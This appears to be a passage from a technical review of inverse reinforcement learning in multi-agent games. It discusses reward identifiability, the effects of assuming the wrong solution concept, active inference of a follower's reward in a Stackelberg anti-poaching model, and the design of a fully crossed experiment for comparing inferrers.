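Freihaut and Ramponi suggest a stricter definition, under which a feasible reward must support all the equilibria of the original game. In Chicken, the two equilibria without randomising would be enough to restore the conflict, because each driver would have to prefer going straight when the other swerves and swerving when the other goes straight. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight 10% of the time. Requiring the reward to support this equilibrium too would show that going straight, compared with swerving,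 loses nine times as much when the other driver goes straight as it gains when the other swerves.

These equilibria are hard to obtain because players usually demonstrate only one, and computing even one is intractable in general Markov games. The definition also allows a feasible reward to add equilibria that the original game lacks.

Watching the same player with several partners is more practical. Fu and colleagues recommend it but don't try it. Villin and Dimitrakakis later used this kind of variation to separate altruism from intrinsic reward.

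Fu and colleagues instead tried a narrower class of rewards. They simulated a first-price auction with four bidders, whose values for the item varied randomly around means of 1, 1.33, 1.66 and 2. They then inferred the reward of the bidder with the lowest mean using two methods. The first method was given the rule that turns bids into payoffs and had to find only the bidder's mean value. The second represented the reward with a neural network. To test the results, they lowered the three rivals' means by 1 and solved the auction again.

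| Source of the bidder's strategy | Payoff against original rivals | Payoff against new rivals |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Single inferred value | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Neural reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Copy of the original strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |

Against the new rivals, strategies optimised for the single inferred value earned 99% of what those optimised for the true reward earned, while strategies optimised for the neural reward earned 79%. The neural reward had already lost 13% against the original rivals, so the new rivals account for only part of its shortfall. The neural reward did no better than copying the old strategy, though the results of copying varied a lot between runs.

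Both inferrers assume Nash equilibrium, so the difference between their results comes from the reward class. The narrow class worked because these simulated bidders cared only about the item's value minus the price. But some students in Bajari and Hortacsu's auctions seemed to enjoy winning. A reward class that omits this enjoyment would produce wrong estimates of their values, and the error would carry over into the next auction.

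Fu and colleagues also propose a formal standard for rewards that work with any partner. Whatever the partners do, the best return under the recovered reward should be within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under the true one. But a reward can meet this standard and still lead to the wrong choice. If the true reward is 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right, a recovered reward with the two numbers swapped has the same best return but favours turning right. It would be safer to find the best reply to each partner under the recovered reward and measure that reply's regret under the true reward.

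### What noisy choices add

Freihaut and Ramponi use entropy-regularised games, whose players make logit responses, to rule out the misleading rewards. These noisy players take every action some of the time, so their behaviour contains information about outcomes that a pure equilibrium never reaches.

In their example, two hunters play a stag hunt. Each gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and 0 if they choose differently. The first hunter has precision 0.5 and the second has precision 1. In equilibrium, the first hunts stag 78% of the time and the second 89%. The observer knows both precisions and that the hunters have the same payoffs.

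Let $x$ be a hunter's advantage from choosing stag over hare when the other hunts stag, and $y$ the advantage from choosing hare over stag when the other hunts hare. Dividing each hunter's log-odds by their precision gives two equations:

$$0.89x-0.11y=2.58,\qquad 0.78x-0.22y=2.14.$$

The solution, $x\approx3$ and $y\approx1$, is correct. Only these two numbers affect the hunters' incentives, so the reward tables that add or remove equilibria no longer fit.

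The payoffs can be identified here because two hunters with the same payoffs face partners who behave differently, which gives the observer two different equations. If the hunters had equal precision, they would go for stag equally often, and the two equations would be the same. Freihaut and Ramponi recommend these games for their unique equilibrium, but that uniqueness isn't what identifies the payoffs.

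The result also depends on knowing the precisions. If the observer wrongly assumes a precision of 1 for both hunters, the same frequencies give $x\approx0.5$ and $y\approx-8$. A negative $y$ means a hunter would rather chase a stag alone than share a hare hunt, so the hare equilibrium disappears again. A hunter with these rewards hunts stag even when their partner always hunts hare, and so gets 0 instead of 1.

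Here a wrong behavioural assumption causes the defect in the inferred game. The inferred rewards reproduce both hunters' frequencies exactly, so the observer cannot detect the error from the data. An unlucky choice among rewards that fit the data equally well could produce the same defect.

Another way to identify the rewards is to restrict their form. Freihaut and Ramponi consider rewards that are the sum of one term for the player's own action and another for the opponent's. In a zero-sum game with logit responses, such rewards are identifiable up to a constant. In a one-step game, however, they give each player an action that is best whatever the other does, which removes the strategic problem. The rewards recovered from Chicken also gave each player such an action.

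### New starting positions

In their tests on large populations, Chen and colleagues changed how actions affect states. A smaller change, starting from a different state with the same players and dynamics, can also reveal that the assumed solution concept is wrong, even when both it and the correct one are forms of Nash equilibrium.

In an open-loop Nash equilibrium, each player sees only the starting state and commits to a full sequence of actions. In a feedback Nash equilibrium, each player sees the current state at every step and reacts to it. A player considering a deviation must therefore account for the others' reactions in a feedback equilibrium but not in an open-loop one.

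An invented example shows why this matters for inference. A leader stands at 0 on a line and a follower at 1. The leader wants the follower to end up at 0. It moves first, and it minimises the square of its own move plus 8 times the square of the follower's final distance from 0. The follower then moves halfway towards the leader, because it wants to be close but also dislikes moving.

With feedback, the leader knows that the follower will react, so its best move is to −2/3, which leads the follower to move to 1/6. In the open-loop version, the leader treats the follower's move as fixed, so it stays at 0 because moving would only lower its reward.

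Now suppose an inferrer that assumes open-loop play sees the leader move to −2/3. The true costs can't explain this move under that assumption, so the inferrer has to attribute another motive to the leader. For example, a leader that wants to be at −1 itself, and puts a weight of 2 on its squared distance from there, would make exactly the same move.

If the follower starts at −1 instead, the true leader moves to 2/3 and draws the follower to −1/6. The inferred leader moves to −2/3 as before, and the follower ends up at −5/6. The inferred leader's true cost is 6, compared with 2/3 for the true leader and 2 for a leader that stands still.

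Li, Chiu and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of comparison on simulated driving data in *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations*. A leading car tries to guide a second car into a target lane, and the second car tries to line up with the leader and hold a steady speed. Four cost weights are unknown. In the true costs, the leader puts no weight on its own position and a weight of 8 on the follower's distance from the target lane.

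The demonstrations came from a 40-step feedback equilibrium. Li and colleagues made ten noisy copies at each of ten noise levels. In one condition, both inferrers received the full state at every step. In the other, they didn't receive the cars' speeds, and they received no data at all from step 11 to step 19.

After inference, Li and colleagues solved each set of recovered costs for a feedback equilibrium. They measured how far the resulting paths were from the noisy data and from the noise-free originals. For randomly chosen new starting positions, they measured the distance from the paths under the true costs. They plot the errors but don't list the values. The feedback inferrer recovered more accurate costs than the open-loop inferrer and better predicted the paths from new starting positions.

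The invented example suggests why. Under the true weights, an open-loop leader would have no reason to steer, because it doesn't care about its own position and assumes it can't influence the follower. The open-loop assumption therefore rules out the true weights, so this part of the error comes from the wrong solution concept rather than from ambiguity.

The mistake may have been detectable here from a poor fit to the data. The leader starts in the target lane, heading straight, and the only other term available to the inferrer penalises distance from that lane. A positive weight on that term wouldn't make the leader steer either. An open-loop inferrer should therefore have trouble reproducing the leader's steering when there is little noise. The published measures can't settle this, because Li and colleagues describe all of them as using the feedback solver. Using the same solver throughout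 is a good way to compare recovered costs, but it doesn't show how well the open-loop inferrer fitted the data under its own open-loop assumption.

The two inferrers also used different optimisation methods. In a second test with three cars, one driver's cost included a collision-avoidance term that caused numerical problems for the open-loop solver. Li and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on large weights. The feedback inferrer again did better, but some of its lead in that test could be due to numerical issues.

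A more basic limitation is that the data always came from feedback play, which matched the feedback inferrer's assumption. The experiment shows that wrongly assuming fixed plans can do harm, but it didn't test the reverse error, in which drivers fix their plans in advance and the inferrer assumes they are reacting.

Ambiguity remains even for the matched inferrer. Li and colleagues prove that in some games, several cost functions that aren't multiples of one another produce the same paths from every starting position. This ambiguity is harmless when only the starting position changes, but it could matter if one of the drivers were replaced. Penalising large weights can reduce the number of solutions, but it may rule out the true one.

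### New leader policies

Sometimes the observer is also a player. A park ranger might see how poachers respond to patrols, infer what they want, and use that to plan better patrols. The poachers will respond to the new patrols too.

Bergerault and colleagues model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. They assume that the follower makes a logit response with a known precision. They then measure how much the leader loses by planning with the recovered reward $\hat r$ instead of the follower's true reward $r$:

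$$\text{loss}=\max_{\mu}J(\mu)-J(\hat\mu),$$

where $J(\mu)$ is what the leader earns from policy $\mu$ after the follower has responded according to $r$, and $\hat\mu$ is the policy that looks best under $\hat r$. Unlike regret, this loss allows for the follower's reaction.

They call a reward strategically identifiable if the data determine it well enough to make this loss small. The exact reward may remain unknown, as long as the differences between the remaining candidates don't affect the leader's decision.

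Data from one fixed pair of policies can fail to meet even this weaker standard. The proof uses two games that look identical under the leader's old policy. In a simple case, the leader plays its first action with probability $q$ and earns 1 whenever the follower chooses response $b$. The follower's advantage from choosing $b$ is $q-\tfrac12$ in one game and $\tfrac12-q$ in the other.

If the leader has always used $q=\tfrac12$, the follower is indifferent in both games and chooses $b$ half the time, so even a million observations would not show which game is being played. At precision 1, the leader could raise the frequency of $b$ to 62% by playing $q=1$ in the first game or $q=0$ in the second. Choosing the wrong value of $q$ would lower it to 38%.

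Bergerault and colleagues show that such a pair of games exists whatever the old policy was. No algorithm given only responses to that policy can guarantee, with probability above one half, a loss below a positive constant. This constant depends only on the precision and is about 0.08 at precision 1.

All of this loss comes from ambiguity, since the observer knows exactly how the follower turns rewards into behaviour. A leader who stays at $q=\tfrac12$ is no worse off than before, but misses a gain of 12 percentage points. A method that returns every feasible reward, like the one in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, would at least show that the candidate rewards imply opposite policies.

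Trying a different policy solves the problem in this example. If the leader played $q=1$ for about 40 rounds, the follower's responses would be enough to tell the two games apart with roughly 95% reliability.

The active method of Bergerault and colleagues chooses these trials systematically. It assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features with unknown weights $\omega$. After each response, it updates its maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\omega$ and picks the next policy by

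$$\mu_{\text{next}}\in\arg\max_{\mu}\ \operatorname{tr}\!\bigl(G^{-1}\,\mathcal I_\mu(\hat\omega)\bigr).$$

Here $\mathcal I_\mu$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much a response to policy $\mu$ should reveal about each combination of weights, and $G$ is the information collected so far. The inverse of $G$ is large for combinations the data have revealed little about, so the rule favours policies that test those combinations.

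With $K$ observations, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Bergerault and colleagues prove that no method can beat that rate in the worst case. Their guarantee requires a warm-up phase whose length grows exponentially with the precision and the possible size of the weights. In the anti-poaching test described below, skipping the warm-up made little difference.

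Choosing policies actively matters most when few of them are informative. In one artificial game, only the first of the leader's many actions affects the follower's reward. That action earns the leader 0.88 on average, compared with a safe 0.75 for any other, but a leader who never tries it learns nothing about the follower and has no reason to switch. The active method quickly found the informative action, while two methods that chose policies at random fell further behind as the number of actions grew.

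The anti-poaching test uses a model of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, built from records of elephant movements. Rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules, and poachers choose among 23 locations. The poachers' reward has three unknown weights, for patrol coverage, the value of the animals at a location, and the product of the two.

Bergerault and colleagues compared the active method with two others, one that kept a single random patrol policy and one that drew a new random policy each round. All three fitted the same logit model by maximum likelihood, so they differed only in which patrols the poachers responded to. Three other methods learned from experts who were playing an equilibrium. One of these used the fact that the game was zero-sum and received twice as many observations.

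Over 50 runs, the active method roughly matched or beat all the others. On the patrol objective used in training, it performed close to the best expert-based method. Its advantage was clearer when the researchers gave the rangers ten new objectives, such as protecting different parts of the park, and planned patrols for them without collecting more data. They chose these objectives from 500 random candidates to be as different from one another as possible.

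A single patrol policy in the park experiment produces 22 independent comparisons between locations, which is normally more than enough to determine three weights. The experiment therefore measures how quickly different patrols reduce uncertainty about those weights, not the permanent loss from the two-game proof.

It also does not test a wrong solution concept, because the simulated poachers did make logit responses. Assuming the wrong precision would do the rangers little harm here, because they know their own objective and the errors in the estimates of the poachers' precision and reward would cancel. But poachers who responded differently, for instance by avoiding wherever they last met a patrol, could mislead the active method as easily as a passive one.

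## Detecting a wrong solution concept and designing a fair comparison

An inferrer that assumes the wrong solution concept often fits its demonstrations as well as one that assumes the right concept, because it can adjust the rewards to make up the difference. With logit responses, setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability with which the agent takes it guarantees a perfect fit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves this for any single agent who takes every action some of the time.

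For data A from the bridge, where each driver goes 20% of the time, the recipe gives −0.22 for yielding and −1.61 for going. It also works for any number of players who choose independently, because each player's reward doesn't depend on what the others do. The drivers could be playing a Nash equilibrium, following a habit or rolling dice, and a logit inferrer would fit them equally well. An inferrer that assumes exact equilibrium can also fit them, by using the all-zero reward.

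The usual checks reveal little about whether the assumed solution concept is correct. A flexible enough reward class guarantees a good fit to the demonstrations. A method that assumes Nash equilibrium already constrains regret to be zero, so measuring low regret under the recovered reward only confirms that the software solved the problem. Both checks test the rewards and the solution concept together, so an error in one can hide an error in the other.

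### How much harm a small error can do

Most of the theory on wrong behavioural models concerns a single agent. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when the recovered reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. An inferrer that assumes Boltzmann rationality recovers such a reward as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. If the reward must also rank all the other policies correctly, the inferrer can be wrong only about the agent's Boltzmann precision. An inferrer that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification under either standard.

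*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces these yes-or-no standards with a distance between rewards. It proves that if behaviour varies continuously with reward, arbitrarily small errors in the assumed behaviour can lead to almost the largest possible error in the reward. For example, an agent choosing between two actions at precision 1 takes the first 50.5% of the time if it is better by 0.02, and 49.5% of the time if it is worse by 0.02. An error of one percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the agent's apparent preference.

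A slightly wrong discount factor causes a different problem, because the bonuses and repayments in reward shaping cancel only at the right discount factor. If a state's bonus is 1,000, an inferrer that assumes a discount factor of 0.90 can add this shaping without affecting its fit. At a true discount factor of 0.91, the same shaping leaves a net penalty of 10 for entering the state. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies, but their later theorem shows that this is not guaranteed.

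These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate note that a narrower reward class might exclude them. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small, adversarially chosen errors in the human model can be disastrous. But they proved that the reward error is at most proportional to the model error when the likelihood is strongly log-concave, which roughly means that it has a single sharp peak. Skalse and Abate object that there is usually no such peak, because many rewards fit the data equally well. The bridge example has this problem in data B, where the drivers take turns and every crash cost of at least 0 fits equally well under correlated equilibrium.

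The negative results carry over to games immediately, because a game in which only one player's actions matter is a single-agent problem, but the positive results don't. Suppose the true crash cost is 5 and both drivers choose the better action 80% of the time, whatever the stakes. Each driver then goes 20% of the time, and inference that assumes logit choice with precision 1 gives a crash cost of 10.9. Yielding is the best reply to the current partner under both costs, as the single-agent theorem implies. But if the partner starts going only 10% of the time, the best reply is to go under the true cost and to yield under the inferred one.

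Tolerance of a wrong precision can fail in games too, as it did in Freihaut and Ramponi's stag hunt.

### Can actions reveal the solution concept?

Lin and colleagues claim that actions cannot reveal the solution concept. This is nearly right if the observer watches one game under fixed conditions and places no restrictions on the rewards. No behaviour can rule out central control or correlated equilibrium, because any behaviour is consistent with either if all rewards are zero. Nash equilibrium and logit response require players to choose independently, so correlation between their actions can rule them out. Logit response also requires every action to have a nonzero probability.

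Observing the same kind of game with different payoffs can reveal much more. Kashaev and Salcedo call a solution concept discernible if it can explain the data only when it generated them. They study games in which each player has two actions, such as entering a market or staying out, and the researcher observes a separate variable that shifts each player's payoff. If the players are airlines, this variable could be the distance from the market to each airline's existing network.

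If a market is so remote for the second firm that it would never enter, the first firm's decisions there show how profitable it would be alone. Its decisions in markets the second firm always enters show how profitable it would be with a rival. Once researchers know these payoffs, they can see which outcomes occur in markets where several are reasonable.

Kashaev and Salcedo prove that, under these conditions, researchers can distinguish Nash equilibrium from other rationalizable behaviour. Researchers can also identify collusion, in which firms choose the outcome with the highest total profit, even though they cannot recover every firm's individual payoffs in that case.

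The proof makes the strong assumptions that the distances, or whatever else shifts the payoffs, have an unlimited range and affect behaviour only through the payoffs. Without the second assumption, researchers generally cannot establish that firms played Nash equilibrium even if they know every payoff parameter, because behaviour could depend in any way on cost shocks that the researchers don't observe. Kashaev and Salcedo extend this warning to laboratory experiments, but it applies only if some part of the payoffs is hidden from the experimenter. An experimenter who sets the crash cost to 4 and sees independent drivers go 30% of the time knows that they aren't playing a Nash equilibrium.

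### Checks an observer can run

**Correlation in joint actions.** With joint records, an observer of data B quickly sees that the crashes the Nash inferrer predicts never happen. Weaker correlation takes longer to detect. If each driver goes 20% of the time but crashes happen in 2% of encounters, instead of the 4% expected if the drivers acted independently, an observer needs about 500 encounters for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. In a Markov game, the observer may need that many visits to each state.

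Correlation doesn't always mean that the players coordinate. Suppose two drivers choose independently, each going 30% of the time at rush hour and 10% at quieter times, and half of their encounters happen at rush hour. Each driver then goes 20% of the time overall, and both go in 5% of encounters. If the records omit the time of day, the drivers will seem to coordinate, because independent choices at a constant 20% would lead both to go in only 4% of encounters.

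Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address a similar problem for a single decision-maker, such as a doctor who knew something the records omit. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. A version for games could measure how much the players would have to know beyond what the records show.

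A solution concept explains nothing about the players' choices if the only rewards that satisfy its constraints are trivial, meaning that they make every policy equally good. An easy test is to fix one payoff difference at 1 and check whether the constraints still have a solution. For data A, a central controller fails this test when the value of crossing alone is fixed at 1.

With any plausible penalty for crashing, the failure is also too large to be explained by slight errors in a controller's plan. If a crash can't benefit the drivers, their total reward in data A is at most 0.32 per encounter, whereas a controller could get 1.

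The check can also reject a correct concept if the reward class is too narrow. Given data A, a Nash inferrer limited to rewards that don't depend on the other driver's action returns a trivial reward even if the drivers played a Nash equilibrium.

If an inferred reward fails to predict behaviour with new partners or under new rules, the cause could be ambiguity (several rewards fitted the old data) or a wrong solution concept. To tell which, the observer should test every reward that fitted the old data, not only the one the algorithm returned. If some of these rewards predict the new behaviour, ambiguity is enough to explain the failure. If none do, either the solution concept or the reward class is wrong.

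For example, suppose the observer of data A knows neither the crash cost $c$ nor the reward for crossing alone, $g$. One driver then meets a partner who goes only 10% of the time, learns this, and starts going 60% of the time. Exact best responses require indifference in both situations:

$$0.8g-0.2c=0,\qquad 0.9g-0.1c=0.$$

Under the Nash assumption, the only solution is $g=c=0$. This reward is trivial, so adding the new partner shows that the assumption is wrong. A logit response at precision 1 fits both situations, with $g$ about 2.2 and $c$ about 15.7.

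Single-agent research offers some guidance on which new conditions to try. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments can guarantee that a reward transfers, even if they don't fully identify it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that first cycles through the available environments, then requests demonstrations wherever it estimates they will be most informative about the reward. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods.

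They aim to reduce ambiguity and assume a logit expert with known precision. If that assumption is wrong, their guarantees include an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. In a game, new rules can also change how the other players behave and which equilibrium they reach, so the observer should record everyone's new behaviour.

**Likelihood.** Another option is to compare how probable the demonstrations are under each concept. This works well when the reward class is narrow. In the bridge example, ten encounters in data A's proportions are about 570 times more likely under Nash equilibrium with a crash cost of 4 than under the noisy controller with its best-fitting crash cost of 0.66.

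But likelihood can't separate Nash equilibrium from logit response on data A, because both reproduce the frequencies exactly. A Bayesian comparison would still favour one of them, but which one depends on the prior. Suppose the prior on the crash cost is Gaussian with mean 0, and the drivers play the equilibrium in which they behave alike. With a standard deviation of 10, the comparison favours logit response at precision 1 by about 2 to 1. With a standard deviation of 3, it favours Nash equilibrium by about 86 to 1, because the narrower prior makes the crash cost of 10.9 implied by logit response very implausible.

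The observer can also leave the solution concept open and report every reward that fits the behaviour under at least one candidate concept. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, take a similar approach to an AI agent whose beliefs about the world are unknown. They consider every model of the world compatible with the agent's behaviour and rule out a decision only if another is better in all of them. In one example, a medical AI must choose between two treatments for patients who also take a new drug. The AI's expected benefit from the second treatment could be anything from 0.4 lower to 0.8 higher than from the first, so an observer can't predict its choice.

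Even so, a set of surviving rewards can be enough for a decision. For example, the two crash costs inferred from data A are 4 and 10.9. Against partners who go 5% of the time, going is better than yielding at either cost. Against partners who go 10% of the time, whether going is better depends on the assumed solution concept, so a designer would need more evidence.

This approach can still give the wrong answer if the true concept isn't among the candidates. Allowing every possible concept doesn't help either, because a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to recover both a reward and a behavioural model from one dataset. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof of this by Armstrong and Mindermann.

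### A fully crossed experiment

To measure the error a wrong concept causes, an experiment should generate demonstrations under each of the four concepts and give every set to all four inferrers. In the bridge example, suppose the true crash cost is 4, crossing alone is worth 1 and the observer has unlimited joint records. Under Nash and logit, both drivers use the same strategy and keep to one equilibrium, with logit precision set to 1. The correlated drivers play the equilibrium with the highest total reward and take turns equally often, and the controller has its drivers do the same. The table gives the inferred crash costs, calculated directly.

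| Demonstrations generated by | Central-control inferrer | Nash inferrer | Correlated inferrer | Logit inferrer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central controller | At least −0.5 | Ruled out | At least 0 | Ruled out |
| Nash equilibrium | Ruled out | 4 | 4 | 10.9 |
| Correlated equilibrium | At least −0.5 | Ruled out | At least 0 | Ruled out |
| Logit response | Ruled out | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4 |

The central-control and correlated-equilibrium rows are identical because both concepts produce drivers who take turns. The experiment therefore also needs games where the two concepts lead to different behaviour, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Games with one equilibrium, such as the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, show the effect of the concept alone because they don't require equilibrium selection. Repeating the experiment on the stag hunt and the bridge would then show how much selection adds. In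 those games, all inferrers whose concept needs a selection rule should use the same one, first the correct rule and then a wrong one.

All the inferrers need the same reward class, prior, joint records and rule for choosing a reward. Lin and colleagues used different rules for different concepts in their grid-world experiments, which made it impossible to isolate the effect of the concept. One solution is to give every concept the same small probability of a random action, say 1%. Each concept then assigns a nonzero probability to any demonstrations, so every inferrer can return the posterior mean. Researchers should also repeat the whole table with another prior and another reward class to see whether these matter more than the concept.

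### Comparing rewards and policies

Before measuring the distance between two rewards, researchers have to remove differences that don't affect behaviour. Skalse and Abate do this for one agent with a distance called STARC. For each reward $R$, they consider all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping, or by moving reward between possible next states without changing the average. They take the smallest of these, $\bar R$, and calculate

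$$d(R_1,R_2)=\frac12\left\lVert\frac{\bar R_1}{\lVert\bar R_1\rVert}-\frac{\bar R_2}{\lVert\bar R_2\rVert}\right\rVert_2 .$$

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. (If $\bar R$ is zero, the division is skipped.) Ordinary Euclidean distance can be misleading because it puts a reward far from 100 times itself and two tiny rewards with opposite signs close together.

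In a one-step game under Nash equilibrium, correlated equilibrium or logit response, researchers should also remove any bonus that depends only on the other players' actions. They can do this by subtracting player $i$'s average reward over its own $m$ actions, separately for each combination of the others' actions:

$$\bar R^i(a^i,a^{-i})=R^i(a^i,a^{-i})-\frac1m\sum_{b^i}R^i(b^i,a^{-i}).$$

Central control needs a different distance because only the players' total reward matters to the controller. In the stag hunt, for example, the first distance is 0 if each hunter gets 2 more whenever the other hunts hare. But the STARC formula gives 1/3 when applied to the hunters' total reward with its average subtracted. The experiment should report both distances for every cell.

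The subtraction isn't safe in most Markov games, because players may be able to steer towards states where the others' actions earn them a bonus. In these games, researchers should remove only shaping, separately for each player. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives a single-agent method that picks one reward from each equivalent set by fixing the average reward in every state. It also shows that this choice can matter if the transition probabilities or discount factor change, so a small distance in the original game doesn't guarantee good behaviour after such a change.

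The experiment should therefore also measure policies. Researchers can solve the game under each recovered reward with the same solver, then record the resulting policies' regret and total payoff under the true rewards. In the bridge example, a Nash solver given the logit inferrer's cost of 10.9 produces a policy in which each driver goes 8.4% of the time. Each driver's regret is 0.53, because going is much better than yielding against a partner who yields so often. Yet regret alone would not show that the wrong reward makes both drivers better off, earning each an average of 0.05 per encounter, compared with 0 in the symmetric equilibrium under the true rewards.

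It is also worth recording whether the inferrer ruled out the solution concept it assumed, how wide a range of rewards remained possible, and how well those rewards predicted behaviour with new partners and new rules. A ruled-out concept should count as a detected error. If the software still returns a reward, researchers should report that reward's error separately.

A fair comparison is between each mismatched cell and the matched cell in the same row, because both use the same demonstrations. Comparing different rows can mislead because some behaviour contains much less information about the rewards. For example, with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the matched inferrer for the central-controller data returns a crash cost of 7.7, an error of 3.7. The Nash inferrer's error on the logit data is only 2.0, even though it assumes the wrong solution concept.

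The main existing comparisons each cover only part of such a table. Even Chen and colleagues, who used two inferrers and two generating concepts, did not use both kinds of demonstration in the same game. They could complete a two-by-two table by adding a planner's demonstrations to the investment model and selfish agents' demonstrations to the virus model.
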